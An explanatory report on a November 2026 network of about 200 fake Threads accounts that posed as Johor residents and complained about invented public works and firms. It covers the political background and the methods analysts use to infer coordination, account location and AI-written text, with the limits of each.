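# The fake Johor project complaints on Threads, November 2026

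## Johor, Threads and fake accounts: the background

In November 2026 nearly 200 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, posed as residents of the Malaysian state of Johor and complained about public works and companies that do not exist. The Johor government reported suspicious accounts to the police and to the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC), the federal regulator of online content. On 27 November the Singapore broadcaster CNA published an investigation of the network, *‘Snoring Doughnut Dragon’* (2026), which reported that none of the accounts appeared to be based in Malaysia.

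### Johor and its government

Johor lies at the southern tip of peninsular Malaysia, across a narrow strait from Singapore. About four million people live there. The state has an elected assembly of 56 members, and whoever commands a majority in it heads the government as menteri besar, which some English reports translate as chief minister.

Malaysia is a federation, so the Johor state government is responsible for only some of the state's roads and public services. The federal constitution gives the states control of land, local government and public works for state purposes, which include roads and bridges outside the federal network. Under the state government, city, municipal and district councils look after local streets, street lighting, drains, markets and parks. The federal government is responsible for public hospitals, schools and the main highways, and shares responsibility for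 water supply with the states.

The November posts dealt with the same general subject. According to Malaysiakini's *Johor govt reports suspicious social media accounts over project claims* (2026), the accounts made allegations about development projects and public facilities, and many described projects worth hundreds of millions of Malaysian ringgit (RM). At four ringgit to the dollar, RM100 million is US$25 million, a plausible price for a large public building or a stretch of road. A state government receives real complaints about such projects, so an invented one is somewhat harder to spot.

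The menteri besar, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, also chairs the Johor branch of Barisan Nasional, the coalition that governs the state, and represents Machap in the state assembly. Complaints about wasted money or neglected works in Johor reflect on him both as head of the government and as a party leader. He therefore had an obvious interest in showing that the complaints were false, which is relevant when reading his account of the affair.

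His public statement on Facebook, reported by Malaysiakini on 16 November, was nevertheless fairly careful. He said that many of the posts used similar wording and named companies that seemed strange, and that most of the accounts had no followers, but he did not say who was behind them. He wanted investigators to find out whether the accounts were authentic and whether anyone had coordinated them. He said his administration remained open to criticism and would review every complaint. He also hoped for mature and responsible political conduct during "the election season", although Johor had already held its election.

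### Which election season?

Three coalitions matter here. Barisan Nasional ran Malaysia's federal government for six decades until 2018. Pakatan Harapan is the coalition of the current prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. PAS, the country's largest Islamist party, leads Perikatan Nasional. Their alliances differ between federal and state politics. Barisan is part of Anwar's federal government but competes with Pakatan in state elections, and it allied with Perikatan in those held in 2026, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia sets Nov 14 for Melaka state election* (2026) explained.

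In the Johor election on 11 July 2026, Barisan won 48 of the 56 seats and Pakatan won the other eight, down from 12 in 2022, according to CNA's *Johor polls* (2026). Barisan had held 40 seats before the election and nearly doubled its vote to 1.1 million, according to *Johor polls*, Teoh's (2026) analysis of the winners and losers. Onn Hafiz therefore had a large majority in the assembly when he faced the November complaints.

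Pakatan also lost seats in Negeri Sembilan, a smaller state to the north-west. Across the two states it kept 19 of the 29 seats it had held, by The Straits Times' count, which works out at 11 of 17 in Negeri Sembilan alone. Candidates in Melaka, which borders both states, filed their nominations on 31 October, and voters went to the polls on 14 November. Barisan won 21 of the 28 seats, the same number as at the previous election, and its alliance with Perikatan won 24 in all, according to unofficial results reported in AsiaOne's *Setback for Anwar's coalition as BN-PN sweeps 24 of 28 seats* (2026).

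Onn Hafiz's remarks appeared in the press on the morning of 16 November, less than two days after the Melaka polls closed. The Straits Times had reported in October that Anwar was considering holding the national election in the second half of 2027. On 25 November, he said on television that the vote had to take place before February 2028 and would probably fall shortly before or after National Day on 31 August 2027 (Malaysiakini, *GE16 likely before or after National Day 2027, says PM*, 2026).

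The election season was therefore most likely the Melaka campaign, the run-up to the national election, or both. It was not a Johor state campaign, because the new assembly can sit for five years and, unless it dissolves early, Johor will not elect another before 2031. The Melaka election fits poorly as a target, since people in Johor could not vote in it and the posts were about Johor's public works. The national election fits somewhat better because Johor's voters will take part, but in November 2026 it was still most of a year away. These dates do not establish a motive. Political actors had reasons to care about the standing of Johor's government, but the timing is equally consistent with a motive unrelated to elections.

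The November appeal may also have been a stock plea rather than a considered claim that the accounts served some campaign. Onn Hafiz had used much the same terms in early June, just after the assembly dissolved, when a false list of Barisan candidates spread online. He said an election period would inevitably bring slander, rumours and fake news, and urged all parties to behave maturely and responsibly, according to The Star's *Viral Johor BN candidate list is fake, says Onn Hafiz*.

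Officials had given Malaysians many such warnings by then. Nine days before the Johor vote, the federal communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, told voters about attempts to set up fake accounts with candidates' pictures to spread misinformation, according to Bernama's *Johor Polls*. By mid-August he said more than 8,410 fake accounts had been identified since the Johor election. That figure, from The Star's *Over 8,400 fake social media accounts exploiting 3R issues identified, says Fahmi* (2026), covers accounts that exploited race, religion and royalty, the "3R" subjects that Malaysian officials treat as the most inflammatory. Complaints about roads and buildings belong to a different category, so the count does not show how common accounts like those in November were. It does suggest that the number alone would not have made 200 fake accounts remarkable in Malaysia that year.

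### How a post reaches readers on Threads

Meta launched Threads in July 2023 as a companion to Instagram, its photo-sharing network. Users write short posts, with or without pictures, and others can like, repost or reply to them. Four features of Threads are relevant to the Johor case.

The first is how easy it is to open an account. At launch, Threads users joined with an Instagram account, and Instagram has traditionally asked new users for a name, a date of birth and an email address or phone number. These details do not prove that the holder is the person named, or that someone who claims to live in Johor Bahru does. Some countries now require platforms to check users' ages, which makes sign-up harder. But a check that applies only to people who sign up in one country will not stop someone abroad from opening an account and claiming to live in that country.

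Tagging means naming another user's account in a post, with an @ sign before the username, so that the user is notified. Residents with real complaints post in public mainly to tag the politician or council responsible, hoping that somebody in the office reads the notification. Tagging works equally well for an account with no audience. If one hundred such accounts tag the same politician, the politician's staff may see a hundred complaints that hardly anyone else sees. Users can restrict who may tag them, but a politician who wants to hear from the public has some reason not to.

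Replies are another way for an account with no followers to reach people. A reply appears beneath the post it answers, so an account can reach a newspaper's readers or a politician's supporters by replying to the newspaper's or politician's posts. Fake accounts can also reply to one another, and a complaint with several replies from apparent neighbours looks more like a local grievance than a complaint with none.

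The recommendation feed matters most for judging how far the posts could have spread. The main feed on Threads mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts that Meta's ranking software selects from elsewhere, partly by predicting which ones the user will like or answer. A post from an unknown account can therefore reach strangers even if the account has no followers, and if they respond, the software may show the post to more of them.

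Onn Hafiz observed that most of the accounts had no followers. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, since a new account set up for a single purpose often has none, although the same is true of a real resident who has just joined to make a complaint. It is weak evidence that nobody saw the posts, because Threads can recommend posts from unknown accounts, though that does not show that it recommended these. View counts would show whether people saw the posts, which follower counts and the number of posts cannot.

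The size of the potential audience in Malaysia is also hard to estimate. Meta reported more than 400 million monthly Threads users as of August 2025, but that figure is worldwide and doesn't show how many people in Johor might have seen the complaints.

### Fake accounts, bots and influence operations

Public discussion of cases like this one tends to mix several claims that need different evidence, so it helps to separate them at the start.

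A *fake account* presents its holder as someone they are not, whether a person or a program does the posting. The best-known examples are probably those of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg whose paid staff posed as Americans under invented names around the 2016 US presidential election. The accounts that staff ran by hand were fake, but they were not bots.

A *bot* is an account whose posting is wholly or largely automated. Bots can be open about being automated, and they do not need generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images or sound from patterns in its training data. For years, a Twitter account named after Big Ben marked each hour by posting the word "BONG" once for every stroke of the clock. A few lines of code are enough to do this, and the account deceived nobody.

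The distinction matters because each claim needs different evidence. Showing that an account's holder does not live in Johor shows that the account is fake. Showing that it is a bot takes evidence about how the posts were published, and showing that generative AI wrote them takes evidence about the text. The phrase *AI bot network* combines these claims and adds others, since it describes a group of bots under common control whose text or images come from generative AI. An operation could fit only part of that description. For instance, a person could ask a chatbot for fifty complaints and paste them in by hand.

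In February 2026, police in Johor investigated 12 fake TikTok accounts that falsely claimed all residents were eligible for a state aid payment and led them to websites that collected their personal details. The Johor police chief said four of the accounts used AI to imitate the face and voice of Khairin-Nisa Ismail, a member of the state government (Malay Mail, 2026). The use of AI to imitate a politician does not show whether a program or a person operated the accounts.

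*Coordination* means that accounts follow a common plan while appearing independent. A residents' association that openly asks its members to post about a flooded road does not meet this definition, because it does not hide its plan. Neighbours angry about the same road may also use similar words without any plan. Similar wording, the feature Onn Hafiz pointed to, is therefore a reason to investigate but does not by itself establish coordination.

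An *influence operation* is an organised, covert effort to shape what a public believes or how it acts. The term would not ordinarily cover the TikTok accounts, because their operators used the false claim about aid to get personal data. An operation that does fit the term made news in Malaysia in September 2026. It used about 1,000 fake accounts on X and a fabricated news outlet. Anthropic, a US AI company, exposed the operation and linked it to a technology company in Istanbul that sells influence services. The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026) described the alarm this caused among Barisan politicians.

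The same case illustrates *attribution*, which means establishing who controls or paid for an operation. These can be different people. A contractor may run the accounts for a client, perhaps in another country, who chooses the target and pays for the work, so naming the contractor is only part of attribution. Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026) lists the remaining questions: "Who was behind it, who financed it and whose interests it served?" An account's location does not answer them either. Even if the Threads accounts operated from outside Malaysia, as they appeared to, their client could have been a foreign government, a business, or somebody in Johor.

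## What the accounts posted and how they were found

The affair became public on the morning of Monday 16 November 2026, when Onn Hafiz wrote on Facebook that the state had gone to the police and the MCMC. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported his post, and newsrooms in Malaysia and Singapore covered the story that day. CNA's investigation followed on Friday 27 November. Bernama gave no date for the earliest posts or the police report, so its report shows only that the posting had begun before that Monday.

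### The statement of 16 November

Onn Hafiz's remarks are slightly stronger in Malay than in English. Astro Awani's *Kerajaan Johor lapor akaun mencurigakan fitnah projek pembangunan, kemudahan awam*, which carried Bernama's Malay report at 10:30, has him calling the sentences and narratives in most of the posts *hampir sama*, "nearly the same". Malaysiakini ran the English version forty minutes later, with only "similar wording". Real neighbours may use similar words by chance, but nearly identical sentences from supposed strangers are harder to explain without a shared script. Bernama quoted none of the posts, however, so its readers had to rely on his description of the wording.

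The Malay report also contains the word *kononnya*, roughly "supposedly", which the English one omits. Onn Hafiz said the posts claimed that projects worth hundreds of millions of ringgit supposedly existed. He was therefore disputing that there were any such projects, a stronger objection than saying the accounts had been unfair about real ones. That objection would also have been easier to test than a claim of unfairness, but Bernama named no project or company. The state government should know what it is building, but it was also the target of the complaints, and on 16 November there was little evidence besides its own word.

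He was more guarded about the accounts, saying that nobody should take it lightly "if there are parties deliberately using fake accounts to make up stories". Bernama called the accounts "suspicious" in both English and Malay and treated coordination as a matter for investigators. It did not say how many accounts there were, beyond "several" in English and *sejumlah* ("a number of") in Malay. It did not name Threads or mention AI.

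Some of this caution disappeared within hours. At 12:27 CNA's *Johor government reports suspicious accounts over false claims about state projects* (2026) still described the accounts as "suspicious", but its headline called the claims false. The Star's *Fact-check claims before believing them, Onn Hafiz urges Johoreans* (2026), published shortly before 14:00, led with his advice to the public to check what they read. By 17:26 a headline in Tamil Murasu (2026), Singapore's Tamil-language daily, reported a complaint over fake social media accounts in Johor. CNA's later findings support that description, but a reader who first saw the story that evening would have taken as settled a question that Onn Hafiz had asked the authorities to investigate.

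### What CNA found

In its investigation of 27 November, published under its CNA Verify label, CNA went further than the state government had by identifying the platform, giving a number for the accounts and addressing where they were based. CNA also reported that the firms the accounts complained about were fake and that the multi-million-ringgit projects in their posts did not exist.

The finding about the projects is probably the most important, because the case no longer depends on the word of Onn Hafiz, who had a political interest in dismissing the complaints. CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, has no obvious reason to protect him. If CNA had found that even a few of the named projects were real, the posts might have looked like clumsy or exaggerated criticism from people with something to complain about. That explanation is much less likely when the projects were invented. One resident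 could misremember a name or a price, but it is hard to see how many residents could independently make the mistake of complaining about works that never existed.

The figure of nearly 200 is CNA's count, and nothing shows that the state government reported the same accounts to the police. The two sets very likely overlap, since both involve Johor, large sums, doubtful projects and strange companies. But the government may have reported only a handful that its staff had noticed, and CNA may have found others afterwards. CNA's count is more likely to understate the number of accounts in the network than to overstate it, because investigators can count only the accounts they find. One person can run many accounts, so there may be fewer people than accounts.

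The network was small by Malaysian standards. When the communications minister gave his August total of fake accounts, he said the authorities were detecting hundreds almost daily, The Star reported. His total averages about 230 a day over the five weeks since the Johor vote, which is more than all the accounts CNA counted in the Threads network. No published evidence connects the August accounts with that network. The November case stands out for its subject matter, because somebody impersonated residents to complain about public works.

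CNA found that no account appeared to be based in Malaysia, which leaves open where they were. "Appeared" is a fair word because evidence of location is usually indirect. The finding would mean little for a single account, since many people from Johor work in Singapore and could complain from there about a road at home. That explanation is much less plausible for nearly 200 supposed residents, none of whom seemed to be in Malaysia.

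CNA's headline opens with "Snoring Doughnut Dragon", in quotation marks, and ends with "fake firms". The phrase is most likely the name of one of the invented companies, which would fit Onn Hafiz's remark about "strange and dubious" names, in CNA's translation. The phrase is in English, but the posts may not have been, since Malaysian companies often have English names and a complaint in Malay would use them unchanged.

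### How such a complaint is put together

In a composite of the reported elements, someone who claims to live in Johor complains about a project, gives a price of perhaps several hundred million ringgit and names a company. The posts may not all have contained every element, but the composite helps to show why a reader might believe one of them and where the deception is weakest.

Claiming to live in Johor makes the writer more credible. Readers reasonably assume that a resident has seen the building site or used the facility, so they are less likely to ask for proof. The claim is easy to make and hard for readers elsewhere to check. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, includes a similar case from May 2026 in its *Threads users* listing. Facebook pages themed on individual US states, reportedly run from Bangladesh, allegedly used local-sounding names to push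 local grievances, and shared apparently AI-generated images opposing data centres.

The American pages posted about a real dispute. Data centres exist and residents object to them, so proving that a page's operator lives in Bangladesh does not refute the objection. The Johor accounts complained about things that did not exist, so anyone who checked what a complaint claimed could discover the deception without knowing anything about the account.

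A complaint that a project is late, overpriced or badly built can distract readers from asking whether the project exists. A reader who starts to argue about whether the money was well spent has already accepted that it does. This may be why a complaint is a better way to make people believe in an invented project than a plain announcement, since people are more likely to ask whether an announcement is true.

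The price makes the complaint sound informed and gives people a reason to be angry. Few readers know what a hospital wing or a flyover ought to cost, so they will not question a wrong figure. But a large price also makes the story much easier to disprove, because a public project worth hundreds of millions of ringgit would normally leave budget papers, tender notices, news reports and a building site that people could visit. A false complaint about a pothole on an unnamed street would have been far harder to expose, but would also have done less damage to the government's reputation.

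Naming a company gives readers someone to blame. The detail is also plausible, because building sites in Malaysia normally display a board with the contractor's name, which a real resident might well copy down. But anyone can look up a name. The Companies Commission of Malaysia keeps a searchable register, and contractors must also register with the Construction Industry Development Board, which requires its highest grade for contracts of this size. A firm missing from both registers is very unlikely to be building a major public work in Johor.

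Few readers would need to check the company register to see that a post naming a company called Snoring Doughnut Dragon was fake. The claimed residence and the price both take some work to check. A duller company name, such as a common surname followed by "construction", would probably have gone unnoticed by a casual reader.

It is unclear why anyone would choose such a name. The operator may have drawn random words from a list, or had software generate the names and never read the results. Inventing a firm avoids accusing a real one that could deny the story or sue, but a dull invented name would have worked just as well. Carelessness seems the most likely explanation, but it would be hard for an outsider to distinguish from a joke or a trial run of the accounts.

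Tagging a politician makes a post of this kind look more sincere to other readers, because it suggests that the writer wants an answer. It is a poor way to deceive the politician, since a menteri besar or local councillor is among the people best placed to know that a project does not exist. Repeated notifications about unknown companies could also easily alert their office that something is wrong. Bernama did not report how the Johor government found the accounts, so we can only guess whether tags helped.

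Someone who saw only one of these posts, and did not pause over the company's name, might have found it believable. The repetition that Onn Hafiz described is visible only to someone who compares many posts, and an ordinary user scrolling through a feed has no reason to do that.

### Whether anyone gave grounds for calling the network AI-run

Bernama's report of 16 November does not mention AI or bots, and neither do the headline and summary of CNA's investigation. No other coverage found so far gives a reason for calling the network AI-run. The description may be right, but for now it is an inference from the look of the posts and the number of accounts.

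In the February case of the fake TikTok accounts, the police explained why they considered the accounts fake. Khairin-Nisa Ismail, the state politician whom some of the accounts imitated, went to the police on a Friday. By the following Tuesday, the Johor police chief had told reporters how many accounts there were and how many used AI to copy her face and voice, according to Malay Mail. The comparison is a little unfair to the Johor government, because the police chief was speaking after an investigation and Onn Hafiz was asking for one. Faked videos are also easier to prove fake, because a politician can say that she never recorded them, while a written complaint from an invented resident has no original to compare it with.

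The known features of the Threads posts fit more than one method. A chatbot could produce strange company names and repetitive phrasing, particularly if nobody edited the output. A simple program or a person with a spreadsheet could do the same by using lists of words to fill in the place, price and firm in a short template. Nearly identical sentences arguably fit the template slightly better, since generative AI makes it easy for an operator to vary the wording.

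## How coordination, location and the use of AI are inferred

Outsiders cannot see who controls a Threads account, where that person is or what software wrote a post. They have to infer these things from public information, such as the wording and timing of posts and the details on a profile. Analysts use different evidence to infer coordination, location and AI use, and they make different mistakes with each.

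### Linking accounts to one another

To detect coordination, analysts first look for features that independent users are unlikely to share. Lin (2026), in *Chinese Network Launches Hundreds of Fake Dating Accounts*, described how NewsGuard, a US company that tracks misinformation, linked 294 Threads accounts posing as women who wanted to marry Taiwanese men. The handles of 118 accounts each consisted of an animal's name and a number of six to eight digits. Seventy of them posted identical dating profiles, and on 90 occasions several accounts posted similar content at the same time. Any one of these signs might have an innocent explanation, but together they make it very unlikely that the accounts were independent.

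Account creation dates can add to the evidence of coordination. Threads was 40 months old in November 2026. If users had joined at an even rate, a random 200 of them would include about five from any given month, so a group with 150 from the same month would need explaining. Sign-ups were uneven, though, with tens of millions in the first days, and a local controversy can also attract real newcomers. Dates are most useful when they fall within a few hours or so of each other and the accounts have something else in common.

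Shared targets are weaker evidence of coordination, because unconnected people can want to attack the same politician. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, described two networks that targeted the same Facebook pages in the Philippines. An analyst who grouped accounts by target alone would have merged them into one operation. If many of the Johor accounts had tagged the menteri besar, that would be weak evidence of coordination, since he is the obvious person to tag.

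Onn Hafiz relied mainly on wording, which analysts can measure. A common method splits each post into overlapping sequences of three words. It then divides the number of sequences that two posts share by the number of different sequences in both posts together. Here are two invented complaints, about projects and companies that do not exist, set in two Johor towns:

- A: "I live in Kluang and the RM300 million bus station by Silver Kettle Works is still not open."
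- B: "I live in Muar and the RM450 million swimming pool by Angry Lantern Works is still not open."

Each post has 18 words and therefore 16 three-word sequences. The first three in post A are "I live in", "live in Kluang" and "in Kluang and". The two posts share four sequences: "I live in", "Works is still", "is still not" and "still not open". Together they contain 16 + 16 − 4 = 28 different sequences, so the shared fraction is 4/28, or about 14%.

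That is low for two posts that plainly use the same template, because each changed word can change up to three sequences. If the analyst first replaces the town, price, project and company with placeholders, the posts become identical and the fraction rises to 100%. The method is even less effective when posts are reworded. "Still waiting for that bus station in Kluang, RM300 million gone" makes much the same complaint as A but shares no three-word sequence with it.

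Some newer methods therefore compare meaning. Software converts each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists even if they use different words or languages. The analyst has to choose the minimum similarity that counts as a match. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) compared only texts posted within a day of each other and kept pairs that scored at least 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

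### From pairs of accounts to a network

To build a similarity network, the analyst treats each account as a point and joins two points if the accounts are similar enough. Accounts that form a dense cluster may be coordinated. Analysts can compare accounts by more than their text. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) also used shared web links, hashtags and reposts, with a separate measure for reposts made within ten seconds of the original. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) added shared images.

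A shared item should count for more when it is rare. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a weight of ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a hashtag used by 5,000 would get a weight of 1.1, while a company name used by only ten would get 6.9. The method then represents each account as a list of weighted items. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions. Johor accounts that complained about the same imaginary company would therefore have strong links, but company names would not link any accounts if every post named a different one.

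Two accounts can also score highly by chance, especially if they post a lot. Silva and colleagues estimated how similar two accounts would be if they picked items at random, given how active the accounts were and how popular the items were. For equally active pairs, the median similarity rose from about 0.2 at ten uses to above 0.9 at 500. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts both scored about 0.74, so a fixed cutoff would have treated them alike. But random choice would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

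Comparing more accounts also produces more false links. Two hundred accounts make 19,900 pairs, so a method that wrongly links one pair in a thousand would produce about 20 false links. Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, and the same method would produce about 50,000. Similarity is therefore much safer for examining a group that already looks suspicious than for searching a whole platform for one.

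### How often coordination detectors are right

Silva and colleagues tested eight versions of their method on nine sets of Twitter data, which mixed accounts from known operations with ordinary ones. They scored each version by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen operation account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best version averaged about 0.75, but its scores ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than guessing, for one of the Iranian operations.

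Even these figures leave out the accounts that are hardest to detect, because the method needs at least ten relevant posts from each account. About half of the nearly 10,000 operation accounts did not meet the requirements. The Johor accounts would also be excluded if they posted only one or two complaints each. The labels came from Twitter, so the test measured how well the method finds the kinds of operations Twitter had already caught.

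*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) avoids the labelling problem by inserting fake campaigns written by a language model into real data from Telegram, a messaging service with public channels. This meant that the channels belonging to each campaign were known exactly. A search for identical text found copied campaigns perfectly but did no better than chance once the model had reworded each post. A search for simultaneous posting had an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of each other, but this fell to roughly chance when they spread their posts over six hours.

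Comparing meanings worked much better. It found every campaign in which each channel made four campaign posts a day, including those that mixed English and Russian. It worked poorly on campaigns that made vague claims once a day, where an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign.

Coordination in the Johor network should be fairly easy to detect. Onn Hafiz described nearly identical sentences, so the operator apparently did not do the rewording that defeats the simplest methods. Odd names also help. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis looked for overlapping words in reworded posts, they got AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 for stories about invented organisations, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for rumours without distinctive names.

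Outsiders would still have trouble collecting the data. According to Meta's *Threads Profiles*, a page for software developers updated in April 2026, the public profile lookup only covers accounts with at least 100 followers. Most of the accounts that Onn Hafiz described had no followers, so an analyst would have to gather their details another way, perhaps by hand.

### Genuine campaigns that look the same

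Even when a detector correctly finds that posts have a common source, people can be misled about what that source is. Unions, charities and residents' groups often give supporters a text to paste, perhaps with a gap for the name of their street. The resulting posts would look a lot like A and B above. Many would appear on the same day and tag the same politician, and some would come from people who had joined Threads just to take part. A similarity network would show a dense cluster, as it would for fake accounts.

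To tell such a campaign from a covert one, an analyst has to look for a public appeal or contact some of the posters. News outlets raise a similar problem because those that rely on the same agencies publish similar text. Antonakaki and Ioannidis searched for overlapping words during the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran. At a setting that caught 80% of the campaign channels, they also flagged five of the eight ordinary Israeli channels (62.5%). That rate is rough because the sample is so small, but an investigator who trusted the detector would have accused one side's media far more often than another's.

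CNA found that the projects did not exist, so a residents' campaign is a poor explanation for the complaints. The shared falsehood is better evidence of a common source than the shared wording. It does not quite prove common control, because users copying a joke from one another could also produce similar sentences about absurd companies. But it would be strange for a joke about Johor to spread mainly among accounts with no followers and no apparent presence in Malaysia.

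Meta has records that could settle such questions, although its answers don't always cover the whole allegation. In November 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that claims of a fake network promoting Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim were unsubstantiated. According to The Vibes' *No evidence of fake social media accounts promoting PM, says Deputy Minister* (2025), Meta had confirmed that it detected no abnormal activity on Anwar's Facebook page. That would not rule out fake accounts praising him elsewhere.

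### What country information shows

Threads shows a country on posts by certain accounts based outside the place where most of their audience is, according to Meta's *About country location displays on some Instagram and Threads accounts*, a help page marked 2024. Meta works out the country from the location stated on the account and from the user's devices and connection. The page does not explain what happens when these conflict.

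This rule is hard to apply to the Johor accounts, since an account with no followers has little or no audience to compare it with. Users can also choose whether to share a location. Lin reported that most of NewsGuard's 294 dating accounts did not share one. Most of those that did were in China, and a few were in countries such as Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, although the women were supposedly in Taiwan.

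CNA found that none of the Johor accounts appeared to be based in Malaysia, but its summary leaves open how many showed another country and how many showed none. If nearly all of them showed another country, the finding is strong evidence that residents did not write the posts. The evidence is much weaker if most showed no country and only a handful showed foreign ones, because many real Malaysians may also prefer not to share their location.

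The country displayed on an account can also be wrong. In November 2025, X began to show where accounts were based, and Fortune (2025) reported that it placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan. Users might have opened their accounts while travelling, or used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their traffic appear to come from a server elsewhere. Domino Theory, a news site, described a case involving hostile comments on the Taiwanese vice president's posts. X showed that many of the commenters had connected through a Chinese app store, but placed them in Taiwan, Hong Kong and other locations, probably because they used VPNs.

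The conflict between the two pieces of information was more revealing than either piece alone. Dawn reported that BBC Verify had found a similar conflict in accounts that claimed to belong to supporters of Scottish independence. X placed two of these accounts in the Netherlands but showed that they used its Android app in Iran. The Threads label that Meta describes gives only a country, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

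With a VPN, someone in Hanoi can rent a server in Malaysia and appear to be there, and someone in Johor Bahru can appear to be in Amsterdam. Whoever ran the Johor accounts evidently did not make them look Malaysian, although this would have been cheap and more convincing. That suggests the operator was careless or expected nobody to check. But an operator inside Malaysia who feared the police would have had a good reason to look foreign.

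Bought accounts are another source of error. Meta says a Threads profile is connected to the Instagram or Facebook account its holder logged in with, and a bought account might still show its first owner's stated location. Sellers are probably easy to find, since Okta, a US login software company, describes a fairly open trade in fraud tools on forums, social networks and Telegram. Two hundred accounts from one dealer could all appear to come from the country where the dealer opened them.

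Analysts often check location against posting times, but this would not help much in Johor. Chia-Tzu Ho, a Taiwanese researcher, looked at 457 posts from the dating network and found that most appeared between 9am and 7pm Beijing time, with a break from noon to 1pm. Lin took these to be Chinese office hours. But Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines keep the same time as Beijing, so the hours would fit an office in any of them just as well. Posting times might help distinguish Johor from Bangladesh, which is two hours behind.

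### Why a foreign account need not mean a foreign client

Even a correct location shows only where the person running the accounts is. In September 2026, Threads users claiming to be schoolmates of the Taipei mayor's son defended him in a row over a publicly funded exchange place. The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported in *蔣萬安兒陷風暴！網軍護航忘刪「一則1000」還寫錯名字* that all the posts came from Indonesia, but another SETN report said only some did. An Indonesian location would be weak evidence that Indonesia had an interest in a Taipei school exchange.

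SETN also reported that the posts contained a leftover instruction, roughly "1,000 each, remember to delete the brackets", and treated it as proof that somebody had paid for them. The mayor, Chiang Wan-an, suggested that such posts often come from opponents posing as supporters. In either case, the person behind the posts could easily have been in Taiwan, and the Indonesian location doesn't show which side they supported.

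Foreign operators may also have no client. AAP FactCheck's *Vietnam disinformation pages masquerade as Australian news sites* described Facebook pages that published false stories about Australian politicians and directed readers to a website full of adverts. Experts told AAP FactCheck that the aim appeared to be to make money from web traffic. Neither Onn Hafiz's statement nor CNA's summary mentions links in the Johor posts, so there is less reason to suspect that motive in the Johor case.

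Outside researchers have misjudged the origin of a Malaysian network before. In 2022, researchers at Clemson University in the United States flagged a small part of a network's activity, which they initially suspected came from China. Meta removed the network and said its own investigation had found links to the Royal Malaysia Police (SoyaCincau, 2022). Meta's billing records showed that the operators had spent about US$6,000 on advertising, most of it paid for in ringgit.

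### Detecting AI-written text

AI-text detectors estimate from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. Many look for statistical patterns, such as unusually predictable word choice, which are hard to detect in a short post. An ordinary Threads post has at most 500 characters. When OpenAI released a detector in January 2023, it warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. The company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

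Newer detectors can do much better in favourable conditions. Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a model write posts in the style of particular Telegram channels, then tested whether a classifier could use short runs of characters to distinguish them from the channels' real posts. It achieved an AUC of 0.96 in both English and Russian. In the same kind of test, a classifier also separated older real posts from newer ones, with an AUC of 0.66, so changes in subject matter probably explain some of the first result.

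The classifier also had advantages that an analyst in Johor examining the Threads accounts would lack. All the AI posts came from one known model, and there were plenty of genuine posts from the same channels for comparison. The analyst would not know which model, if any, had written the Threads posts, and new accounts have no earlier writing to compare them with.

Results for English and Russian may not apply to Malay either. Malaysians often mix Malay and English online and shorten common words, such as *yang* ("which") to *yg*. A detector trained mainly on formal Malay might treat slang as a sign of a human writer, although a chatbot can easily produce slang on request. An investigator would need to know how a detector performs on short Malaysian posts, both genuine and AI-written, before relying on it here.

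Even a detector with low error rates can mislead if few of the posts it examines are AI-written. The table shows the results for 1,000 posts if the detector catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones.

| | 20% of posts are AI-written | 2% of posts are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts | 200 | 20 |
| AI posts flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Human posts | 800 | 980 |
| Human posts flagged | 40 | 49 |
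| Share of flags that are right | 180 of 220, or 82% | 18 of 67, or 27% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but the second has so many human posts that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the AI posts. If only 2% of ordinary complaints about Johor's roads were AI-written, most of the complaints this detector flagged would be written by humans.

Suppose an analyst took one post from each of 200 accounts already under suspicion. The detector would flag about ten if people had written them all, and about 180 if AI had. If the posts were independent of each other, 170 flags would be very hard to explain by chance. But posts from a single template are not independent, because a detector that mistakes the template's stock sentence for AI prose could make the same mistake 200 times.

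### Absurd names and fill-in templates

An account's replies can provide more direct evidence of AI use. In the Taipei case, SETN's *AI帳號拯救萬安大出包？* reported that some of the supposed schoolmates answered almost anything other users asked. They translated text into German, Thai and Vietnamese and supplied recipes for pasta puttanesca and fried udon, until the requests exhausted their AI allowance and a "payment required" error appeared. Unless a prankster staged this, it is far better evidence of AI than a detector score, because no simple template can translate text on demand. It is evidence only about the replies, and a person may still have written the original posts. No similar exchange with the Johor accounts has been reported.

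The only signs of AI use in the Johor posts are strange names and repetitive wording, which someone could also produce without AI by filling in a template. AAP FactCheck's *Collingwood AFL stars targeted by foreign disinformation operation* gives a good example of templated posts. It found that pages run from Vietnam had attributed the same supposed quotes to various coaches and players, and that near-identical posts had appeared about teams around the world.

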